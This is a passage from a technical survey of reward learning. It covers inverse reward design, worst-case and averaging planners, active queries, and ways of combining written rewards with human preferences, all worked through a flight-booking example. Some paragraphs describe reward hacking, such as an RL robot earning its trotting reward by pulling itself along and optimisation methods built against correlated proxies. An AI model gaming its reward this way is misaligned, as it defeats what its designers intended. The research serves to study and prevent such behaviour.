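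*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from a set of rewards consistent with the feedback, without giving them probabilities, and chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. For a planning task, the loss is the regret. The buyer's regret could be as high as 1 with the red-eye and 2 with the daytime flight, so a program that must commit to one flight buys the red-eye. The worst-case planner makes the opposite choice with the same two candidates. Minimising the largest regret also needs no reference point, because a constant added to a reward function cancels out when the program subtracts one flight's reward from the other's.

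Which approach is better depends on how bad an unfamiliar feature might be. If a red-eye could count −20, buying it could leave her 18 worse off, and minimising the largest regret would also lead to the daytime flight. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. If it is too large, the system needs more feedback before it acts. Their algorithm, though, covers only the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another.

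Most of this work uses small grids or simple choices. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply worst-case planning to neural networks. They replace the model of the designer with the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define reward hacking, here called r. The agent prepares for the worst reward function that fits, which means maximising

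r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

E is the agent's average written reward, with the reward rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. χ² measures how much the agent's states and actions differ from the base policy's. A higher r makes the agent rely more on the written reward and lets it move further from the base policy's behaviour.

Suppose the flight buyer used to pick one of her four flights at random, which gave a correlation of 0.72. The best policy under this formula never buys the one-stop flight. Out of every twelve purchases, five are the red-eye, four are the $7 flight and three are the $8 flight. Her average true reward rises from −8.75 to −8.08. The policy still buys red-eyes because the formula treats them as familiar, since she used to buy them. Inverse reward design treats them as unfamiliar because she wasn't looking at any when she wrote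 her reward.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations, and on a language model. It gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, with competitive true reward. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features it hadn't been given. Nobody knows r in practice, so the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The worst-case scores leave out trajectories with states and actions that the base policy never reached, where a faulty reward could do the most damage.

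Better planning can't supply information that the designer left out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with any fixed reward based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information. Averaging over a posterior doesn't avoid this problem, since it amounts to using one fixed reward. Someone who picks one of 15,625 reward functions conveys less than 14 bits, however well the system interprets the choice.

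Some of the missing information could come from a better prior. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying in the 2010s that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. By 2024, Google's Gemini could infer that the owner probably wanted to keep the house of cards. Dragan, who co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*, found querying the model promising, but its answers to moral questions could still flip when the wording changed. Developers also had no good way to turn the information in the model into its training objective. Even a rough prior could be enough for the flight buyer. If the prior probability that she minds red-eyes were 80% instead of 50%, the averaging planner would buy the daytime flight too.

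## Asking for further descriptions

A better prior helps only with wishes that many people share. To find out whether this buyer minds red-eyes, the program has to ask her. It could show her two flights and ask which she prefers, or it could ask for another description, such as a choice between reward functions or a new function for a different list of flights. The program applies the same inference to each answer as to the function she first wrote, and it can choose the questions it expects to be most informative.

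### Choosing among reward functions

In active inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues replace writing a reward function with a series of smaller choices. The program offers a few candidate functions, the designer picks the best, and the program updates its posterior before asking the next question.

Suppose the training list contains three flights. The buyer's weights for price and number of stops are known, and the program assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two possible red-eye weights, 0 and −3.

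| Flight | True reward if a red-eye counts 0 | True reward if a red-eye counts −3 |
|---|---|---|
| $7, nonstop, daytime | −7 | −7 |
| $6, one stop, red-eye | −11 | −14 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |

The $7 flight is best either way. If the buyer can write a function that picks any of the three, she will almost certainly write one that picks this flight. With β at 1, that choice raises the probability of −3 only from 50% to 50.4%.

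Now suppose the program offers her just two functions. The first gives −1 per dollar and ignores everything else, so it leads to buying the $6 flight. The second gives +1 per dollar and −3 for a red-eye, so it leads to buying the $8 flight. She only has to decide which purchase is less bad, even though nobody would write a function that rewards a high price. She picks the second function 73% of the time if a red-eye counts −3, and 12% of the time if it counts 0. If she picks it, the probability that a red-eye counts −3 rises to 86%.

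Small queries work because they force the designer to compare options she would never choose freely. If a designer who makes no mistakes picks the best of ten functions, there are only ten possible answers. A series of choices between two functions can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible rankings. The order of the lower-ranked functions matters because the best option in training may be unavailable later, when the agent has to choose among options like those she rejected.

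To select a query, the program calculates how much information it expects from the answer:

information = Ent(answer) − E[Ent(answer | r)]

Ent is entropy and r is the true reward. The first term measures how unsure the program is about what the designer will answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward. Subtracting the second term rules out questions that are merely hard for her to answer. For example, if two functions lead the program to buy equally good flights, she answers at random, so both terms are one bit and the expected gain is zero. The query with two functions has an expected gain of 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits about red-eyes, while a free choice among all three flights gives about 0.007 bits.

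There are about 75 million ways to choose five functions from a pool of 100, so the program builds each query one function at a time, adding the one that most increases the expected information. It works out in advance the behaviour under every function in the pool, so it doesn't have to plan while the designer waits.

Choosing between functions that differ in many weights can be difficult, so Mindermann and colleagues also tried feature queries, in which the designer sets one or a few weights while the program holds the others fixed. The fixed values determine what the program can learn from her answer. If the program fixes the weight on price at −1 per dollar and the weight on stops at 0, the buyer will penalise red-eyes whether or not she minds them, because the penalty makes the program buy the $7 nonstop. If it fixes the weight on price at +1 instead, her weight on red-eyes can only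 decide between the $6 red-eye and the $8 daytime flight, so her answer shows which she prefers.

The researchers tested these methods with simulated designers who answered 20 queries. One task was to choose from lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to navigate a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The designers saw one training environment, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new ones.

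Small queries, even with randomly chosen functions, led to lower regret than the one-shot method after as few as five answers, even though the one-shot method could repeat its question 20 times. Larger queries did better on the first question, when the program still had to learn what good behaviour looked like. Selecting queries by expected information improved the results further, and building them one function at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries.

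Feature queries also worked when the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, even though the designers only set weights in a simple sum. But when the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a simple sum, it became confident but still had high regret.

The simulated designers made exactly the kind of random mistakes that the inference assumes, and larger queries didn't make them less accurate. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that both points need testing with people. Their method also can't learn about a feature that is missing from the training environment, so it can learn about red-eyes only if at least one is on the list.

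### Where a description becomes a judgement

Mindermann and colleagues made sure a designer could answer every query by looking at the behaviour each function produces. If the flight buyer does this, choosing between the two functions is the same as choosing between the $6 and $8 flights, and the program learns what it would have learned from that comparison. Her answer is then an instance-level judgement, even though it takes the form of a choice between descriptions. When she answers a feature query, she is describing the task if she sets the weight from what she knows about herself, and judging behaviour if she moves a slider until the purchase looks right.

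Kaufmann and colleagues class these queries as proxy rewards. Their condition that the person has been watching the agent seemed odd for a function written in advance, but it fits this case well.

Reward functions are still useful for generating the questions. The space of weights is usually much smaller than the space of trajectories, so a good question may be easier to find. Each behaviour shown is also the best one under some reward function, which probably makes it easier to understand than a random clip.

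People may also choose better reward functions when they can check them against judgements of behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested this with 11 people, using the hungry-and-thirsty task from Booth and colleagues' study. Some of the time, participants could see a score for how well each function agreed with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. Their success rate in selecting functions that trained good agents was 41% higher when they could see the score.

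### Proposing new situations

The buyer would have noticed the missing penalty for red-eyes if somebody had shown her a list of flights from which her function selected one. In He and Dragan's assisted reward design, the program looks for such lists. It proposes an environment, the designer checks how her current function behaves there and revises it, and the program updates its posterior and proposes another environment.

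The inference extends the model of a single written reward to several environments:

P(w̃ | w, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ exp(β Σ w·φ̃ᵢ)

where φ̃ᵢ stands for the feature totals in environment Mᵢ, so what counts is the true reward across all the environments together.

She can revise in two ways. In joint mode, she writes one function that has to work in every environment so far. In independent mode, she writes a function for the new environment alone. Joint mode counts some of the evidence more than once, because the program treats every revision as a fresh observation about all the environments. After four rounds, it has counted the first environment four times, even if she copied most of her weights from the previous draft.

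The program proposes the environment with the highest expected information. For the flight buyer, another list of daytime flights would provide no information about red-eyes. A list with a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, would provide an expected 0.30 bits, and her current function would select the red-eye. The program looks for environments where the plausible true rewards favour different choices. The current function is likely to be wrong in some of those, so the program often finds failures without searching for them specifically.

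He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret in both modes than proposing random scenes or the most crowded ones. One of its proposals, which a search for crowded scenes would probably have missed, was a fairly empty road on which the current reward function still caused a crash.

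They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew these experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules against things like collisions, excessive speed and leaving the road. The experts' reward functions caused the fewest violations in new scenes when the proposals had come from the information criterion. Some of the proposals that experts rated as most revealing showed near misses that broke none of the rules, so searching directly for violations would not have found them.

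Assisted reward design needs a simulator and a realistic range of environments. For each proposal, the program had to plan with 500 candidate rewards in 64 candidate scenes. Solving these 32,000 planning problems took four minutes, even with simple driving physics. If the designer adds a new feature, the program can reinterpret all her earlier reward functions with that feature included. But it can't deliberately vary a feature that it doesn't measure, so if no feature records whether a flight is overnight, it will show her an overnight flight only by chance.

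### Writing one reward function per situation

Tuning a single reward function for several environments is tedious, because a change that fixes behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In Ratner and colleagues' divide-and-conquer method, the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment. The program multiplies the likelihoods of all the functions to get one posterior and plans with the posterior's average weights.

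Averaging the written weights directly would be simpler, but it can go wrong. Suppose the buyer writes −1 per dollar and −5 per stop for her original list of daytime flights. For a second list, with a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, she writes −1 per dollar and −3 for a red-eye. Each function omits the feature that doesn't matter on its list.

| Method | Stop | Red-eye | Purchase from the list with the red-eye |
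|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the written weights | −2.5 | −1.5 | $6 red-eye |
| Average of the posterior | −3.75 | −2.58 | $8 daytime |

The simple average counts her missing red-eye penalty as a weight of zero, which halves the penalty and makes the program buy the wrong flight. The inference ignores the omission because there were no red-eyes on the original list. (The posterior here uses the same candidate weights as before, −5 or −0.5 for a stop and 0 or −3 for a red-eye.)

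Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online, 30 on a grid navigation task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Everyone used sliders to write both separate reward functions and a single joint one. On average across the two tasks, the separate functions took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. They still led to less regret when the researchers also treated the joint function as evidence about the true reward, so the benefit didn't come only from the inference.

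In further grid experiments, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With all five, the designer still has to think about every type at once, and with only two, the trade-off is trivial. The method led to less regret overall, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five environments, not with three, seven or nine.

These results are good evidence that separate functions make it easier to turn a known goal into weights. They don't show whether people would remember more of what they care about, because the researchers showed participants the ideal path and asked them to reproduce it.

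### Asking for more or less of something

Some properties are easy to name but hard to write as a formula. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should walk more softly at night. The robot shows the person how it walks, the person says "softer" or "smaller steps", and the system adjusts the reward and tries again.

The system first has to learn what "softer" means. Engineers rank clips of behaviour by softness, and the system fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rankings to give every clip a softness score. It then trains a reward model that takes a target score for each attribute and favours behaviour close to those targets. Each time the person asks for more or less of an attribute, the system halves the range of possible target scores, so four answers reduce the range to a sixteenth.

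Guan and colleagues counted how many pieces of feedback the system needed to reach each of 20 target behaviours, with a limit of 500. These are the success rates, with the average number of pieces of feedback in successful trials:

| Task | Changes to attributes | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100% (3.8) | 100% (84.6) |
| Changing lanes | 95% (4.0) | 100% (162.3) |
| Lifting with an arm | 100% (2.8) | 60% (159.5) |
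| Moving like a snake | 85% (4.2) | 5% |

The difference is large, but the count leaves out the roughly 200 labelled clips that the system needed to learn two attributes. Labelling those clips is worthwhile if many people will use the same attributes. The test was also easy for attribute feedback, because the targets were combinations of attributes the system already knew. The system failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement.

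A second version of the method learns to make a small change to the clip the person has just seen, so it doesn't need a complete list of attributes. It generally needed more feedback and succeeded less often.

"Softer" is a comment on a particular clip, but it names a feature and changes the reward for later behaviour, so it falls between a judgement and a description. It also conveys less than a weight, because the final settings show how softly and how fast this person likes the robot to walk, but not how much softness they would give up if the robot had to walk faster.

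With a language model, people can make such comments without anyone training the attributes first. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how users of Text2Reward watch the trained agent and say what it did badly. The model then rewrites the reward code. But it has to find a formula for "softly", a problem Guan and colleagues avoid by learning from clips.

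### Which procedure suits which problem

| Situation | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|
| There is one training environment, and the system can measure the features that matter. | Choosing among reward functions, or setting a few weights at a time |
| There are a handful of environments, and each involves only some of the features. | Writing a separate function for each environment |
| There are too many environments to inspect, and a fast simulator is available. | Having the system propose environments |
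| People can name the property they want, but nobody has a formula for it. | Asking for more or less of an attribute |

Some of these methods combine well. For example, He and Dragan's independent mode is Ratner and colleagues' method with the system choosing the environments. If test runs are slow or take place on real hardware, separate reward functions are probably the best choice, because the designer needs fewer rounds of tuning. All three inference methods need at least a rough model of the environment to predict how the agent would behave under other reward functions.

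### Questions chosen with a language model

A system can also use earlier teaching to decide what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names the feature it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues find this neglected feature by measuring how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations, since the features the person attended to vary little. Features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, also vary a lot, so a language model removes them first.

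In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person taught well, sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero, and discards what it learned about neglected ones. In simulations, this improved the results by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard way of selecting comparisons. Much of the gain seems to come from discarding, because careless demonstrations had introduced errors that the robot would otherwise have used its first questions to correct. However, the diagnosis can be wrong, and a robot that discards good information starts at a disadvantage.

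A language model can also represent the uncertainty about a person's preferences. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses one to model which preference functions are likely, given the person's remarks and rankings of trajectories. The system then selects questions that are both informative and easy to answer. Its tests included planning routes on real road maps.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) considers an assistant that can ask a fixed number of questions before it responds. To find out which criteria the user cares about and what they want for each, the assistant has to know how preferences tend to go together. If travellers who insist on nonstop flights usually dislike red-eyes too, the answer to a question about stops is also evidence about red-eyes. The flight program would have to ask about each, because its prior treats the two weights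 as independent.

Other systems ask the writer nothing after the initial description. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes reward code and a second model watches videos of the trained robot. The second model describes what looks wrong, and the system uses those comments to decide which earlier version to revise and how. This can catch a four-legged robot that earns its reward for trotting by pulling itself along with its front legs. Human judges preferred the resulting behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other methods. The approach suits this task because "trot" means much the same to everyone. But a video model that watched the program buy a red-eye flight couldn't tell whether this buyer would mind.

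## Combining descriptions and judgements in one probability model

Suppose the program asks the flight buyer to choose between two flights. It then needs a way to weigh her choice together with the reward function she wrote. Jeon and colleagues provide a method, which they call reward-rational choice. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice that the person made because of its consequences.

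### Feedback as a choice among options

For each kind of feedback, the designer of the learning system specifies two things. One is the set of options the person was choosing from. The other is the behaviour that each option stands for, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or the press of an off switch. The model then assumes that people tend to choose options with a high true return:

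P(c) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for, and R is the true return of that behaviour. The sum runs over all the options c′. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the model uses their average return.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
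| Written reward | Every reward function the person might have written | What the agent would do in the training environment under that function |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | The movement so far and then standing still, or the whole planned movement |
| "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | Any movement that fits the instruction |

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model when the options are two trajectories, and the likelihood used in inverse reward design when the options are reward functions.

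The options are often implicit, and the designer may guess them wrongly. There can also be a very large number of them. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, of which there may be infinitely many, and proposes treating feedback as a set of rankings instead. The set of rewards a designer could have written is also very large, so inverse reward design has to approximate its normalising constant.

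### Multiplying the likelihoods

Once both kinds of feedback have a likelihood, the program can combine them. For each candidate true reward, it multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of every piece of feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is correct if the pieces are independent given the true reward, meaning that the buyer's written function would not help predict her answers if the true reward were already known.

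Take the buyer's original function, which she wrote while looking at two daytime flights. The program started with even odds on −5 and −0.5 for a stop, and on 0 and −3 for a red-eye. It now asks her to choose between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, and she picks the daytime flight. With β at 1 for both kinds of feedback, the calculation is:

| Stop | Red-eye | Likelihood of the written reward | Likelihood of the preference | Product | Posterior |
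|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 10% |
| −5 | −3 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 62% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 4% |
| −0.5 | −3 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 24% |

The probability that a red-eye counts −3 rises from 50% to 86%. The red-eye's average reward is now about −8.6, compared with −8 for the daytime flight, so a planner that uses averages buys the daytime flight. It no longer needs to be cautious to make the right choice. The probability that a stop counts −5 stays at 72% because neither flight in the question had a stop.

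One source can also help the program interpret the other. Suppose the buyer had instead chosen a $6 nonstop red-eye over a $6 daytime flight with a stop. Without her written reward, the program would treat this partly as evidence that she doesn't mind red-eyes, and the probability of −3 would fall to 37%. Her written reward makes it more likely that she was avoiding the stop, so the probability falls only to 42%. If a stop were known to count −5, the probability would fall only to 47%.

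Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. They begin with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and a written reward that works in two training environments. Many candidates fit that reward, but some bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two other environments. A correction to one of the robot's movements removes some of these candidates, and one comparison removes the rest. Every remaining candidate produces the best movement in all four environments. The example illustrates the method more than it tests it, because the feedback came from a known true reward and contained no mistakes.

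A second source helps most when it resolves an ambiguity the first leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided that neither already rules out everything the other does. But within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* finds that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity. So it makes sense to ask for judgements about situations the writer of the reward function didn't consider.

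### Asking which feature mattered

The program can also ask the buyer why she chose the daytime flight. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their preference. Their model assumes that the more a feature contributed to the difference in reward, the more likely people are to name it.

In the flight example, the price difference counts 2 and the red-eye counts either 0 or −3. If the program offers only these two reasons, the buyer names the red-eye 73% of the time if it counts −3 and 12% of the time if it counts 0. The comparison has the same likelihoods, so multiplying by them again raises the probability of −3 from 86% to 97%. That is probably too confident, since the same thought may well have produced both answers. Basu and colleagues describe the independence of the two answers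 as a design choice. With this choice, someone who makes a mistake in the comparison can still provide useful information about the feature.

They tested the method on driving styles, using rewards made up of seven features. In simulations, the additional question led to a more accurate reward from the same number of comparisons, even when the simulated people made mistakes. They also had 10 students answer 20 questions of each type, then showed them how a car would drive under the two learned rewards in 10 new scenes. The students chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. This is a practical benefit, but each feature question required two answers, so the comparison doesn't hold effort constant.

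Letting simulated people say "I don't know" to the feature question improved the results. But when the algorithm also accounted for the possibility of these answers while choosing its questions, it learned much more slowly.

### Setting the reliability of each source

The calculation for the buyer used the same β for her written reward and her preference, but there is no reason for them to be equal. She may find it easy to choose between two flights and hard to write down weights, or the other way round. If β for the comparison were 0.25, her choice would raise the probability of −3 to only 60%, and the averaging planner would still buy the red-eye. If β were 5, the probability would be over 99.99%.

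A high β is dangerous when she makes a mistake. Suppose a red-eye really counts −3 but she picks one by accident. The probability of −3 then falls to 23% if β is 1, and to 0.7% if β is 5.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied how much this matters for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They estimated β for each type of feedback by giving people a known reward function, asking for feedback based on it, and finding the value that best explained their answers. In simulated grid tasks, this worked about as well as knowing the correct value and, when the feedback was poor, much better than setting β to 1.

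They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their feedback whatever β the program uses. But if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. Assuming that people are less reliable is therefore safer when β is uncertain.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, such as ignoring long-term consequences, but not with excessive optimism about what would happen. In a study with seven people, it improved what the system learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system chose which type of feedback to request.

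Reliability can vary even within one type of feedback. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a β of 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. For a reward gap of 1, these values imply that people choose correctly 83% of the time without the feature question and 99.6% of the time with it. The feature question may have made people think harder, but the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in fewer features, which were probably easier to compare.

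Ghosal and colleagues didn't test written rewards, but their calibration method would still apply, since a researcher could ask people to write a reward function for a task with a known score. Experts in Booth and colleagues' study often failed when asked to do this. A program shouldn't treat a written reward as more reliable than a comparison just because the reward took longer to write.

### When the sources conflict

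A lower β allows for random mistakes, but sources can also conflict because the model of one of them is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. If a program models both her words and her habits as reliable, every candidate reward fits at least one of them badly, and the posterior depends on small differences between these poor fits.

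Multiplying the two distributions can produce false confidence. Suppose a buyer's written reward suggests a weight of −5 for a stop, while her past purchases suggest 0. A program might represent each as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their product is a normal distribution centred on −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. It puts 95% of the probability between −3.9 and −1.1, which almost rules out both of the original values. The distribution would be just as narrow if both sources had suggested −2.5.

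Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a program should become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, takes one reward function from each of two sources, simulates agents following each function, and mixes their trajectories in random proportions. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over rewards that lead to behaviour between what the two sources recommend. They prove that following any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two original functions.

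This guarantee is modest, and it depends on taking each source as a whole. The true reward might instead match some weights from one source and some from the other, so a second version of the method also simulates agents whose weights mix the two.

The researchers compared the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but can't reverse any of these steps. They paired each method with a planner that avoids destroying options it might need later. In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With the original method, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast available. With the second version, it left the flour alone to keep pasta available, since pasta would be best if each source was wrong about the food it favoured most.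 The better choice depends on how the sources went wrong, which can't be determined from the conflict alone.

Multiplying normal distributions failed even when the sources agreed. Both favoured cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1, but the combined distribution still gave a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent didn't bake one. The fixed width was too wide here, and it is too narrow when sources conflict. Adding the two reward functions also worked badly. When one source rewarded toast and the other gave a smaller reward for cake, the agent always made toast, only because its reward was larger.

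These results come from a toy environment, and the method needs a separate round of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant chooses among four flights: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice asked for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest. Any of the four could be best, depending on how she trades money against time, so the assistant should check with her before booking, which is simpler than running the method.

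### When the sources share an error

Conflict between the two sources at least provides a warning. If both are wrong in the same way, they agree, and multiplying their likelihoods makes the program more confident in the error.

Suppose the booking page marks overnight flights with a small symbol that the buyer never notices. She writes a reward function that selects a $6 red-eye over an $8 daytime flight, and later picks the red-eye again in a comparison. If we count each as one choice between the two flights, the first raises the probability that she doesn't mind red-eyes from 50% to 77%, and the second raises it to 91%. But she missed the symbol both times, so neither choice is evidence of how she feels about flying overnight.

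Multitask inverse reward design preserves whatever the two sources agree on, so it doesn't correct errors they share. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when the sources agree on something undesirable. None of these experiments measures how often people's descriptions and judgements share an error. Shared errors are probably common when the same person provides both using the same display. Showing her the flights in a different format, or asking her after she has taken one, would make the second source more independent.

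Independence can also fail because the person chooses which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot near lava or switch it off. If every possible correction leads through lava, the decision to switch the robot off is evidence that lava is bad. A robot that took this into account learned more from the same feedback. But if people choose the type of feedback at random, treating their choice as evidence makes the robot's conclusions worse.

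### Joint models and averages

The examples so far use short lists of candidates or simple weights. With neural networks, the easiest way to combine sources is to train a separate reward model on each and average their predictions. Metz and colleagues did this with their six simulated kinds of feedback. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, where a simulated pair of legs learns to walk, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the models that were more certain didn't fix this.

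Including every source isn't necessarily best. In preliminary tests on the running task, every pair of sources without corrections did better than either source alone. Corrections were the weakest source in those tests, and averaging gave them as much influence as the others.

Averaging also prevents one source from helping to interpret another, the way the buyer's written reward helped to interpret her choice of a red-eye over a flight with a stop. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one network on preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. For each state and action, the network predicts an average reward and the uncertainty around it. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, and training raises the combined likelihood of all the feedback. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight for each source, but still has to set or estimate the likelihoods'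 reliability parameters, such as β.

Combining sources in one probability model did substantially better than averaging separate models in all four environments used for the comparison. Using all four sources gave the best or nearly the best results in four of six environments. In one of the other two, a lunar landing task, demonstrations alone did better. With the total amount of feedback held constant, combinations matched or beat the best single source in the control tasks, but in the small grid tasks it was often better to take all the feedback from one informative source.

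Baur and colleagues also corrupted one source at a time in the grid tasks while the model still assumed normal reliability. With faulty preferences, ratings or stops, the joint model kept at least 90% of its performance in the two main tests. With faulty demonstrations, it kept only 38% to 50%. Three good sources can therefore often compensate for a bad one, but not when the bad one strongly influences the result. A program with only a written reward and some preferences has less protection, because it has no third source to help decide between them. All the feedback in this study was simulated, and none of it was a written reward.

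### Starting with one source and refining with another

Many systems use their sources in two phases, most often demonstrations followed by comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found support for this order in simulated grid tasks where the robot chose which type of feedback to request. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later for refining it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* reports a similar pattern. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when feedback was limited to five pieces, and comparisons narrowed them most when it was unlimited.

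The order makes sense only if the first source is reasonably reliable. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people made many mistakes, even if they were equally unreliable at both. A poor demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative.

The reasons for starting with a written reward are similar. A written reward can cover many situations at once, and an agent trained on it usually behaves sensibly enough for people to compare real trade-offs instead of random movements. Starting this way works less well if the reward leads the agent to avoid the situations where judgements would be most useful.

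In a full probability model, processing a given set of feedback in a different order gives the same posterior, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The order affects only which questions the program asks and which behaviour people see. But if the second phase retrains a neural network only on the new feedback, the network may lose what it learned in the first.

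## Correcting a written reward with preferences

To keep preference training from overwriting a written reward, an engineer can leave that reward as it is and learn only what to add to it:

r(s, a) = written reward(s, a) + g(s, a)

Here g is the correction term, usually a neural network. An algorithm fits g to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each answer from the sum of the written reward and g.

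This form can express any true reward, because g can be the difference between the true reward and the written one. The approach therefore saves data only if that difference is simpler than the true reward. The flight buyer's weights for price and stops are correct, so g has to supply one number, whereas a reward learned from scratch would need three.

### Fitting the correction to one answer

Suppose the buyer prefers an $8 daytime flight to a $6 red-eye, both nonstop. Her written reward is −8 for the daytime flight and −6 for the red-eye, which ranks the red-eye higher. The correction can reverse this ranking by lowering the red-eye's reward by more than 2 or by raising the daytime flight's reward by more than 2.

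Suppose g applies only to red-eyes. Lowering g always makes her answer look more probable, so with a single answer there is no best value. A penalty on large corrections, such as 0.1·g², solves this. The algorithm then minimises

log(1 + exp(2 + g)) + 0.1·g²

where the first part is the negative logarithm of the probability of her answer.

| g | Penalty for the prediction | Penalty for the size of g | Total |
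|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| −2.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| −4 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 1.73 |

The minimum is at about −2.2, which gives the red-eye a score of −8.2, just enough to reverse the ranking. Her true weight is −3, and more answers would bring g closer to it. If she answered the question ten times and chose the daytime flight seven times, g would be about −2.6. If she chose it 73 times out of 100, g would be about −2.96.

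It also matters which flight the correction changes. Suppose all four of the buyer's flights are on sale and g adjusts the score of one flight instead of a feature.

| Flight | Written reward | Red-eye lowered | $8 flight raised | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7, nonstop, daytime | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| $6, one stop, daytime | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| $6, nonstop, red-eye | −6 | −8.2 | −6 | −9 |
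| $8, nonstop, daytime | −8 | −8 | −5.8 | −8 |

Both corrections agree with her answer, but only lowering the red-eye's reward leads the program to buy the best flight, which costs $7. Raising the $8 flight's reward makes the program buy that flight and waste a dollar.

### Residual reward models

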